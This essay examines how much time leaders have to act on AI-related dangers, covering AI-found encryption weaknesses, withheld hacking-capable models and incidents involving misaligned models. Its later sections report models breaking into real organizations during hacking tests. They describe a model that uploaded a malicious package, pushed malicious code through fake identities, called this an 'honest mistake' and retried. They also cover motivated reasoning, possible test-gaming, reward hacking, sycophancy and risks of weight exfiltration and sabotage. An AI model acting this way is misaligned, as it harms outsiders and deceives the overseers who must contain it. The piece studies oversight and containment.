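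A promise to keep a person in charge also doesn't give that person more time. A president with four minutes to decide is fully in control but has almost no chance to hear an objection. Agreements on communication might help more. In September 2026, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for incidents involving AI and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). After the false alarm of November 1979, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Jimmy Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger", and the Carter administration took 20 days to deliver a reply. A quick explanation of an accident could stop the other side from preparing for war, but only if its leaders believed it.

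A written agreement may exist even if none has been published. In September 1976 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a protocol updating their arrangements for urgent messages about nuclear incidents, and it seems to have stayed secret until an American archive released it in 2013. A secret text could still guide the officers who handle a warning if they knew about it.

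## Dangerous capabilities found in testing

An AI company can learn of a danger early because it tests new models before customers can use them, whereas a missile warning reaches a president at a moment the attacker has chosen. If a test shows that a model can do something harmful, the company can withhold the model, tell the government and take advice. Decision-makers may then have months, because the danger grows mainly if someone else makes the same discovery or the secret leaks. Officials still spoke of urgency after two such discoveries in 2026. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview proved very good at finding flaws in software. By December, researchers testing unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI had found weaknesses in the encryption that protects much of the internet.

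### The encryption discoveries

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. A customer's phone and a bank's website share no key when they first connect, so they use public-key cryptography to agree on one and to confirm that the website is genuine. Public-key cryptography is secure because nobody knows how to solve certain mathematical problems in a reasonable time. RSA, which its inventors published in 1978, depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Elliptic-curve cryptography came later, uses shorter keys and depends on a different problem. Quantum computers use quantum physics to do some calculations far faster than ordinary computers. A large enough one would break both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, but none that large exists yet.

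Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary phones and servers, but it relies on problems that researchers expect to be too hard even for a quantum computer. According to computer scientist Steven Bellovin's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026), the NSA began telling its suppliers in 2015 to prepare for the switch to post-quantum cryptography, and NIST, the US standards agency, published the first standards in 2024.

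On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some current cryptography "in recent months". The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the post-quantum standards. The companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not publish their methods, the discovery dates or the names of the affected algorithms.

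Outsiders tried to work out the names from the NSA's December 2 guidance. In it, the agency told operators of sensitive government networks to check for elliptic curves other than two large ones, and accepted one of those two, or RSA with 3,072-bit keys, as a stopgap. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda concluded in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) that the common 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Others were less sure. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) collects reactions, including the objection that the NSA had dropped P-256, the best-known of these curves, from its approved list a decade earlier. It also quotes the security writer Bruce Schneier, who had heard from a reliable source that P-256 was broken but warned that cryptographers use "broken" in a special sense.

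A cryptographer calls a method broken when an attack needs fewer steps than it should, even if nobody could carry it out. A 256-bit curve is supposed to force an attacker to take about 2¹²⁸ steps. Suppose an attacker's computers could take a billion billion steps a second:

| Steps the attack needs | Time to find one key |
|---|---|
| 2¹²⁸ (the intended strength) | About 11 trillion years |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | About 40,000 years |
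| 2⁹⁰ | About 39 years |
| 2⁸⁰ | About 14 days |

The curve is broken in every row after the first, but only the attack in the last row would worry a bank. The public doesn't know where the new attacks fall in the table. The table also shows why officials might worry about an impractical attack, since shortening it from 2⁹⁰ steps to 2⁸⁰ would cut the time it takes from 39 years to two weeks.

### Why replacing encryption takes years

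An organization can't switch until it knows where it uses the old methods, and few keep a complete list. These methods are in websites, payment terminals, staff badges, software updates and machines that nobody has touched for years. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the guidance told operators to list their algorithms, update the systems that issue digital certificates, and decide what to do about equipment that they can't update.

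Certificates are the slowest part. They let a computer check that a website or program is genuine, and each depends on a chain of signatures that leads back to a trusted key. Valsorda points out that the check is secure only when no vulnerable trusted key remains, because an attacker needs only one. Secret communication is easier to protect, since major browsers and many websites can already use a post-quantum method to agree on keys.

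The NSA has long known that the work would be slow, estimating that new cryptography can take 20 years or more to reach every sensitive government system (Tom's Hardware, *U.S. National Security Agency Issues Update on Quantum-Resistant Encryption*). In 2022 it published requirements for post-quantum algorithms, with routers and similar equipment expected to switch by 2030 and browsers, servers and cloud services by 2033 (OODA Loop, *NSA sets 2035 post quantum cryptography deadline*).

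### Why delay is costly before any attack works

A spy can record encrypted messages today and read them years later, once an attack becomes possible. The NSA says that adversaries are already recording them. According to the cryptographer Michele Mosca, an organization is in trouble if the time its secrets must stay secret plus the time it needs to switch encryption is longer than the time until an attack works.

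Suppose an attack will work in 10 years and an organization will finish switching in 3:

| What the messages contain | How long it must stay secret | When the last message under the old method stops mattering | Can a spy read it in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping orders | 2 years | Year 5 | No |
| Medical records | 30 years | Year 33 | Yes |
| Names of intelligence sources | 75 years | Year 78 | Yes |

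Bellovin similarly said that the NSA needs to keep some secrets for 75 years or more, while he doesn't care who might read his purchase history by then. Each day that a hospital or an intelligence agency stays on the old method, a spy can store another day of its messages, which nobody can protect afterward.

That harm builds up slowly. A spy who has recorded a ministry's messages for ten years gets about 0.2 percent more from another week of recording and 10 percent more from another year. Recent messages may be worth more than old ones, but a year's delay would still do much more harm than a week's. Officials could therefore take a week to hear objections to a public warning, but a ministry could not safely put off the switch for a year.

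### What "immediately" meant

The NSA told operators of sensitive government systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. The immediate step was to start speeding up a long task, and the dates that followed were weeks to years away.

| Who | What they have to do, or plan to do | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers for sensitive US government systems | Buy only products with post-quantum algorithms | From January 1, 2027 |
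| Google's Chrome browser | Stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys | March 15, 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Finish switching their own systems | First half of 2027 |
| Google | Finish switching its own systems | 2029 |
| US federal agencies | Switch their most important systems | 2030 for agreeing on keys, 2031 for signatures |

The January date was already in the NSA's rules, and an order President Trump signed in June had set the dates for federal agencies. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) gives 2035 as the deadline for the remaining federal systems, while Otto writes that the order moved the deadline from 2035 to 2030. Otto may have meant only the most important systems.

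Even the two companies that knew the details gave themselves almost seven months to upgrade their systems, although they promised to finish the critical ones sooner. They had previously planned to take several years. If they had expected anyone to exploit the weaknesses within days, they would presumably have shut down vulnerable services instead of scheduling an upgrade.

The usable time left to other organizations depends mostly on how long they need to switch encryption. Suppose a rich attacker could use the weaknesses in two years. A company that needs seven months to switch has 17 months to decide how. A bank that needs three years has no usable time and should have started a year ago. The bank can still take advice on which replacement to pick, but it has to list its uses of encryption in any case, so staff can start the list immediately while skeptics debate the rest. The NSA's stopgaps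 may also protect systems that can't yet use the new algorithms.

### A week of confusion

The warnings of December 2 followed about ten days of rumors, according to *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026). In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Zvi (2026) thinks many of the rumors began when people misread the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was only guessing that AI companies were keeping major discoveries secret.

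Then two separate findings became mixed up. On November 30, Anthropic published papers about lattices, the mathematical structures behind the main post-quantum standards. The papers describe no practical attack, but Anthropic said they lowered its long-term confidence in the type of lattice those standards use. Two days later, the NSA warned about discoveries affecting cryptography already in use and told people to move to the lattice-based standards. Otto connected the warning to the lattice papers, while Matishak and Martin wrote that the connection was unclear. A reader could reasonably have thought both the old encryption and its replacement were failing. Anthropic and OpenAI did not publicly rule out a connection until December 5.

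Officials tried to calm people from the start. On the day of the NSA's warning, the agency said jointly with the White House cyber office and the US cybersecurity agency that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". But Valsorda noticed that this would still be true if a few wealthy attackers could use the weaknesses immediately. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, undercut some of the reassurance. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that Prince wrote that his company had been briefed, that the news was "a big deal", and that people should assume it concerned anything using RSA or elliptic curves. The NSA's guidance had not singled out RSA. According to *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026), Prince then walked back his statement and told people to follow the NSA's guidelines.

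Bitcoin fell the next day. It uses a 256-bit elliptic curve to prove who owns each coin, so a thief who could work out an owner's private key could spend their coins. *Bitcoin tumbles to $51,000 after Anthropic and tech giants back NSA call* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reported a fall of more than 8 percent, the largest one-day fall in two years, before a partial recovery. *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (Inquisitr, 2026) reported a 13 percent fall, probably because it measured from a different starting price. The price fell below $50,000 on December 4.

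Bitcoin's fall also had other causes. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Falls as Quantum-Security Concerns Meet Leverage and Liquidity Strain* (2026) reported that investors had already taken a record $6.2 billion out of bitcoin funds in November, and that traders who had borrowed heavily were forced to sell. Still, bitcoin's owners had more reason to rush than a bank's customers did, because bitcoin has no one in charge who could announce a date by which it would be safe. Owners could sell their coins or move them to safer addresses. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes a report that four wallets untouched since the network's first year each moved 50 bitcoins within hours of the warning.

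By then, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's NCSC, had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but said it posed no immediate threat (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

### Leaks, secrecy and the people left out

Decision-makers seem to have had months, perhaps years, to respond to the mathematics, but leaks and markets cut that to days. On November 30, according to int08h, *The Information* reported that OpenAI's chief research officer had told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems whose solution might break cryptography. On December 3, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were behind the NSA's warning, and the companies confirmed it that Saturday, two days later. Nobody involved has said that leaks decided either date. But the companies had been discussing with the government when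 to speak, and it seems unlikely that they had always planned to do so two days after a newspaper named them.

Leaks can also shorten the mathematical deadline, because a rival who knows that an attack on a particular curve exists will search for it harder and longer than one who suspects the search is hopeless. This is the best reason for the companies' silence. Knodel similarly argues that responsible communication sometimes means waiting.

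Keeping the method secret was clearly right, but withholding the names of the affected algorithms is harder to defend. The NSA's list of approved curves let specialists make a confident guess within hours, and if they guessed correctly, a foreign intelligence agency could have done the same. The silence mostly confused people who couldn't interpret the guidance, including the owners of systems that were never at risk.

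The private consultation included the two companies, the US government, at least one internet company and the British, but many people with reason to object were not part of it. Soghoian (2026) observed in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that academic cryptographers had said little about the secret findings and that those who knew about them were, as he understood it, sworn to secrecy. They risked losing access to the biggest event in their field if they spoke. NIST, which is responsible for civilian standards, published nothing until a short statement late on December 3. That left the NSA as the most useful public source, although many cryptographers distrust it. It is unclear when NIST learned of the findings.

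Secrecy of this kind makes it hard to find an adviser who will raise objections, because the people who know enough to object have promised not to, and everyone else is guessing. Anthropic, by contrast, showed the lattice papers to the government and to a panel of outside cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, and then published them for anyone to criticize. It could do so because nobody could use the result. If a result were dangerous, a few members of such a panel could review it under a promise of secrecy, with permission to tell the public afterward whether they had agreed with the warning. In the lattice case, there was enough time for such a review.

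### Claude Mythos Preview and the bank chiefs

Anthropic had faced a similar choice in April. During testing it found that Claude Mythos Preview could discover unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and write programs to exploit them. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026) repeats Anthropic's account of engineers with no security training who asked the model for a flaw in the evening and had a working attack by morning. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, and software makers had repaired less than 1 percent of them.

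On April 7, Anthropic announced the model but withheld it from the public. It gave access to about 40 organizations that build or run important software, so that they could find and repair flaws first, and promised to report on the results within 90 days, by July 6. Anthropic gave up sales during the restriction, which it could end whenever it judged that defenders were ready.

The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the CEOs of large banks to the Treasury. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) lists those of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs among them. JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon couldn't attend, but his bank already had access to the model.

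The short notice given to the bank CEOs owed at least as much to their travel plans as to the threat. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that the invitations went out while most of them were in Washington for other meetings. Meeting a few days later would have been less convenient but hardly more dangerous, since Anthropic was still holding the model back.

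Bessent and Powell wanted the banks to understand the risk and take precautions to defend their systems. The people who described the meeting to reporters mentioned no deadline or specific order. The bank chiefs therefore left with a warning, without having made any decision that a skeptic could have stopped, and their own security staff had time to question the warning before the banks spent much money.

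Canada's central bank, finance ministry and large banks also met to discuss the model on Friday, April 10, and the Bank of England planned a similar meeting with British banks and insurers. White House adviser Kevin Hassett said that there was "definitely a sense of urgency" and that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back until officials had "figured everything out", but he gave no date either. On April 15 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell advised companies to take steps that it said were not new: install software patches faster, check their suppliers, limit staff access and improve detection.

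Later events suggest that the banks had months to act. The rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported began only in the autumn, about five months after the meeting. Anthropic's restriction may have contributed to this delay, and so may the time criminals needed to learn to use other models. The autumn attacks exploited weaknesses that were already known, and the law firm's advice was meant to prevent roughly this kind of attack.

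### Whether urgent language is worth its costs

The main argument for using a word like "immediately" is that polite requests had not worked. The NSA had been asking for years, and in 2023 its head of cybersecurity, Rob Joyce, was still describing a "long-term intensive community effort". A manager can postpone a long-term effort every year without anything going wrong, but an unusual warning is harder to put off. This warning surprised Edoardo Persichetti, a researcher in mathematical cryptography quoted in Paoletto (2026), *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*.

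It is too early to know whether the warning's language worked. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their plans forward by years, but they had seen the findings and didn't need the NSA to alarm them. Google set Chrome's date a day after the warning, but it had publicly supported the warning. Better evidence would be hospitals, utilities and small banks moving faster, and they can't have done much in three days.

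Anthropic and OpenAI gave a second reason to hurry, that laboratories outside the United States are doing this research too. Their own experience supports this concern. The two companies, working separately, found weaknesses within months of each other, so a third might soon do the same, and it might not tell anyone. The evidence would be stronger if both had found the same weakness, but they have not said whether they did.

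However, an alarm draws people away from other work. Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, urged faster planning for organizations with sensitive data or critical systems but told most others to improve their general security and take a "measured approach". Valsorda, who wanted a very fast switch, acknowledged that flaws letting an attacker run programs on someone else's computer might still matter more. A hospital that delays ordinary repairs to replace its encryption could end up less safe. People also take repeated alarms less seriously, as Harold Brown feared after the false missile warnings of 1980.

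The more serious risk is switching quickly to the wrong algorithms. In 2005 the NSA urged organizations to move from RSA to elliptic curves. Ten years later it advised those that hadn't moved to avoid spending much on it, because a post-quantum switch was coming. An organization that ignored the first recommendation avoided an extra migration, and if Valsorda is right about the 256-bit curves, it may have been safer in 2026 than one that followed it. Given the lattice papers, a critic could reasonably ask whether the new standards could turn out to have the same problems.

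One answer is to combine an old method with a new one so that an attacker has to break both, which the NSA's guidance now allows. But the most widely available combination includes one of the 256-bit curves that Valsorda suspects, so it would give little protection if the lattice half failed too. An engineer who raised that problem before a company bought equipment could save the company from having to replace it again, though this would take perhaps a few days.

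Officials could get much of the benefit of urgency by giving a date and a first task. Chrome's announcement specified which keys would stop working and when, so the companies that issue certificates can plan for March 15 without having to guess how serious the threat is.

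## Evidence that a model is misaligned

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview because of its capabilities. Tests can also show that a model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims or uses means its developers did not intend. If such a model is causing harm, someone has to contain it, perhaps within minutes. Decisions about training, release or a pause depend on diagnosing the model's behavior, which takes weeks. A leader who treats containment and diagnosis as one decision may leave a dangerous model running until the diagnosis is finished, or may settle on an explanation too early, in the first few days.

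### Why diagnosis is slower than containment

As with an infected computer, an engineer can contain a model without knowing the cause, by ending a test or switching customers back to an older version. Diagnosis is harder because the same act can have several explanations, which call for different remedies. Suppose a model taking part in a hacking exercise breaks into a real company's computers:

| Explanation | What happened | What the developer should do |
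|---|---|---|
| Error | The model had good grounds for taking the company to be part of the exercise | Repair the test and write clearer instructions |
| Recklessness | The model had signs that the company was real, but ignored them or never checked | Change the training, and keep the model away from tasks where carelessness is dangerous |
| Deceit | The model recognized that the company was real and misdescribed what it was doing | Stop trusting the model's explanations, and recheck earlier tests that relied on them |

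Many models write out their reasoning as they work, and investigators read it first. But this reasoning may be incomplete or may not explain what the model did, so investigators also rerun the situation. They do this many times because a model can act differently each time, and they change one detail at a time to see which details affect its behavior. These tests depend on records kept beforehand, and Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity warned in a talk listed by NIST (2026) that investigations of AI incidents fail unless someone has already saved what is needed to reproduce the behavior.

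### The break-ins during Anthropic's tests

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The intrusion lasted four and a half days, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. iTnews' *Weekly Security Wrap* (2026) carried a report that OpenAI did not notice for a week. The news led Anthropic to search the records of its own security tests.

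Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model was attempting a capture-the-flag exercise, where it had to break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left the connection open.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It did so in four separate runs and reached a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data.
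- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

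In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which its first search had missed.

| Step | The three incidents above | The fourth, involving an early Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | April 2026 onward; exact dates not published | January 2026 |
| Tests stopped | July 23 | Run already over |
| Incident found | July 24 | August |
| Affected organizations told | July 27, though one had not been reached by July 30 | By September 9 |
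| Public told | July 30 | September 9 |
| Diagnosis published | September 9 | Preliminary view only |

Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it began looking, before it had confirmed that anything had gone wrong. This was a sensible precaution, but it came too late to contain these attacks, because the runs were over and PyPI had removed the package within about an hour. The long delay was in noticing the attacks, which took about three months for the earliest of the July cases and seven months for the January one. Someone watching the tests as they ran might have shortened that delay, but faster decisions by leaders could not have.

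On July 30, Anthropic mistakenly described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, saying the models had reasonably taken real systems for simulated ones. It withdrew that explanation 41 days later in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which also blamed biased reasoning and recklessness.

In reruns, researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from its run in isolation, and the copies judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the original run, the model had clearly recognized this in its written reasoning for only 1 percent of its actions. The researchers then made the evidence plainer at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to uploading the package. It acknowledged 88 percent of the time, up from 11 percent, that the system might be real, but it went ahead about as often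 as before. It always abandoned its original route only when a message stated outright that it was on the public internet. If the model had simply made an error, it should have changed course sooner.

Deceit was harder to establish. Anthropic found no sign that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. But the model acknowledged possible harm in 27 percent of its answers when told they were private, and in 13 percent otherwise. Anthropic treated this as a reason to doubt the model's sincerity, but not as proof of deceit.

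In July, Anthropic was encouraged that the research model, its newest, had stopped the attack without being told to. But when researchers restarted that model from points in the same run, it usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped only by chance. They could not have learned this from the original record alone.

Anthropic said it had made its early claims about what Claude believed while trying to disclose the incidents quickly. It had good reason to disclose them quickly, because the affected organizations needed to secure their systems and other developers needed to check theirs. But it could have left the explanation open, since that was not similarly urgent. The mistake seems to have done little harm, because Anthropic did not use its early explanation to justify carrying on as before. It later gave METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, access to staff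 and records for an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend, so METR could challenge the diagnosis without delaying containment.

### The British test of July 2026

While Anthropic was searching its records, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was running a hacking test. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI tested seven models on two simulated networks in 122 runs. It allowed internet access and switched off the filters that block hacking to see what the models could do at their best.

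Between July 25 and 28, models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to accept it. An outside developer warned that the code was malicious. The model called the problem an "honest mistake", appeared to correct it and tried to add the code again, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Nobody approved the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

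On the morning of July 28, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The testing team began reading the model's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines involved. AISI told GitHub, which hosts the project, and contacted other affected parties before it told the public on August 4.

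An hour was enough because the team had almost nothing to debate. Stopping the tests delayed some research, while leaving them running might have exposed more strangers to attack. As with Anthropic, the avoidable delay came before anyone knew of the problem. The model had been active for up to three days, and AISI admitted that it had not built real-time monitoring for the test.

AISI was more cautious than Anthropic about causes, saying in August that it could not yet be certain when the model understood that it was acting in the real world. The two organizations shared their findings and published separate analyses on October 23, 87 days after the alert.

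Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation for AISI's analysis, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued its attack in every replay, although when asked separately it usually said that doing so would harm a real person. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 still continued in 3 of 25 replays.

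They concluded that the model was probably engaging in motivated reasoning, favoring whatever conclusion would let it finish the task. For example, it often argued that the maintainer must be simulated because the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, though many real programmers have such a file.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counted unsanctioned actions in 9 of the 43 runs involving Mythos 5. Anthropic also judged the behavior severe, as Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reported. But the two organizations disagreed about something that matters more for future releases, which is whether newer models are safer. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

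| Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Anthropic suggested that better training may have improved its newer models, but Järviniemi and colleagues could not rule out that those models behaved well because they recognized the test. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in a test in only 2 percent of its runs, while the newer Claude models mentioned this much more often. A developer can release the next model with more confidence if training explains the improvement, but if recognition explains it, the low rates of misbehavior are weak evidence of how the models behave when they think nobody is testing them.

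Almost three months of work did not settle this. Waiting for a full diagnosis may mean waiting indefinitely, so leaders need to decide in advance how much doubt they will accept. OpenAI faced this choice with GPT-6 Astra. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that AISI found, before the model's release, that it attacked outsiders more often than its predecessors did. In 89 percent of runs, though, the model's reasoning described the results it was receiving as fabricated, so the test may have overstated the danger. OpenAI released the model with filters designed to block such attacks.

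### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A developer can also hear a warning in good time and overrule it. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI set out what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025):

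- Thursday and Friday, April 24 and 25: The update reached users.
- Sunday, April 27: OpenAI concluded that the model was not behaving as it should, and changed its standing instructions that night to reduce the flattery.
- Monday, April 28: It began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI contained the problem well, because it could apply the new instructions as a partial fix within hours and had a working older version to return to. Its mistake came before the release. Some of its expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the standard tests looked good and a trial with a small group of users suggested that people liked the update. OpenAI had no test that measured flattery. Its decision-makers weighed the testers' unease against these results and released the update, which they later called the wrong decision.

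OpenAI mentions no deadline in its account that would explain this choice, and the existing version of GPT-4o still worked, so users would have lost little if the company had spent another week finding out what bothered the testers. Competition may have made the company impatient, but waiting that week would not have closed off any option. The testers raised their concern while the decision was still open, so they weren't left out for lack of time. The people in charge gave more weight to results they could count. OpenAI has since promised to let concerns about behavior block a release even when it can't measure them precisely.

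A short review can also fail without anyone overruling it. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic reviewed an early version of Mythos Preview under an imposed 24-hour deadline before allowing wider use inside the company, and the most worrying behavior emerged only later. A longer review might have caught more, but some behavior may appear only when many people use a model for real work, so limiting what the model could reach during that wider use was at least as important.

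### How soon developers must report an incident

Lawmakers have had to decide how quickly a government needs to know about a serious AI incident.

| Rules | Incident | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread breach of rights | 2 days |
| | A death | 10 days |
| | Other serious incidents | 15 days |
| EU code of practice, for the most capable general-purpose models | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
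| | A serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| | A death | 10 days |
| | Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | A critical safety incident | 72 hours |

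Some of these rules do not bind developers yet. The EU agreed in 2026 to postpone its main requirements for high-risk systems until at least December 2027. Its code of practice is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it, but Meta has refused. Developers who don't sign must still report serious incidents involving the most capable models "without undue delay". California's law has applied since January 1, 2026, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027.

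Lawmakers evidently think that threats to life or infrastructure should be reported within hours or days, and that most other incidents can wait a week or two. California and New York set different deadlines for similar events, so the exact numbers probably reflect some legislative bargaining. These deadlines are for telling an authority, not for deciding what to do with the model. The EU code's drafters plainly did not expect a diagnosis in the first week, since the code calls for an update at least every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved and a final report within 60 days after it is resolved.

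These periods generally start when the developer learns of an incident or of its model's part in it, so they would not have revealed the January break-in any sooner. Some incidents also fall outside the definitions of what must be reported. California's definition covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls. The break-ins of 2026 injured nobody, and Mythos 5 used its fake identities on outsiders rather than its developer, so California probably did not require a report. Anthropic still told the public six days after finding the first three incidents, and AISI told the public seven days after its alert.

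### When minutes would matter

The best case for real urgency is a model that is copying itself. Once its weights are running on computers that the developer doesn't control, the developer can no longer switch it off, and no later deliberation will bring it back. The decision window closes when the copy is complete. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes:

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy the weights |
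|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | About 19 days |

At the fastest rate, a chief executive would barely have time to join a call, so a duty engineer or an automatic rule has to cut the connection. At the slowest, the company could hold several meetings. A developer can set the limit before any emergency, as long as it covers all the developer's outgoing connections combined. Anthropic has gone further and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic also found no case of Claude copying itself out in the three incidents it disclosed in July.

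A model that helps to build its successors could sabotage that research by weakening their safety tests or planting flaws in their training. This would be urgent because each day of the model's work would leave more for people to recheck. The harm would usually build up over days or weeks, though, so a company would have time to consult after taking the model off research. The investigation could be unusually slow if investigators couldn't trust the model they would otherwise use for it. Järviniemi and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 to classify their results, and Anthropic used Claude to read 9.2 million transcripts in its second search. Investigators who suspected the model they relied on for such work would need other tools or a great many people.

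There is little evidence of such sabotage so far. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, tested four models as coding assistants in an AI company and found no confirmed case. The AI Security Institute later added a test that starts partway through an act of sabotage and measures whether the model continues it. These tests could miss sabotage by a model that recognized it was being tested.

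The third urgent case is a model already deployed where nobody can quickly withdraw it. If a developer has let people download the weights, it can't recall them, so it needs to hear objections before release. Withdrawing a model from a hospital or power company is possible but can be dangerous if staff no longer know how to work without it. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, the agents were already spreading around the world by the time players learned what they were. Leaders facing any of these situations might have no time to consult, although earlier choices about access, release and backup systems would have caused much of the shortage.

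### Suspending first and deliberating afterward

Outside those cases, suspending the model is a holding action that usually gives leaders the time they need. A simple test is to suspend a model if

q × H > S

Suspending a model is worthwhile if the chance that it is dangerous, multiplied by the harm it would do each day if it is, exceeds the daily cost of suspension to users and the developer. Suppose suspension costs $50 million a day and a dangerous model would do $1,000 million of harm a day. Suspension is then worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 5 percent. If the developer can remove the danger by turning off only the model's internet access, at a cost of $5 million a day, the threshold falls to 0.5 percent. The developer can repeat this comparison as evidence comes in, and restore the model when the chance of danger has fallen far enough.

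Withdrawing a model can do considerable harm to its users. Companies that build products on it may have no substitute ready. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* notes that Mythos 5 is available only by invitation, for defensive security work, so withdrawing it would have taken a tool away from people trying to repair flaws before attackers found them. People also become attached to particular models. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users protested, and the company restored it for paying customers within days.

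Developers lose revenue and research time when they pause work, but Anthropic's record suggests they can bear long pauses. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model began to find ways of earning rewards without doing its tasks. In April it froze changes to its training environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains models, for about a month, and found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments in use. After the July incidents, it paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Anthropic chose these measures and described them itself, so its account may leave out some of the losses. Still, a company that can stop part of its training for weeks can usually wait a few days to hear an objection.

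Suspending first has other drawbacks. Testers may hesitate to mention a vague worry, which is all the GPT-4o testers had, if they know it will halt a product used by millions. They may speak up more readily if the likely result is a smaller step, such as delaying a release by a week or restricting one feature. Pausing safety tests also stops developers from learning about other dangers during the pause.

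The monitoring that triggers a suspension also has to rely on what a model does, not on its explanations. Anthropic found that a monitor designed to catch sabotage and extreme recklessness would have missed the PyPI attack, because it accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's new monitors for blocking actions as they happen reliably caught the behavior.

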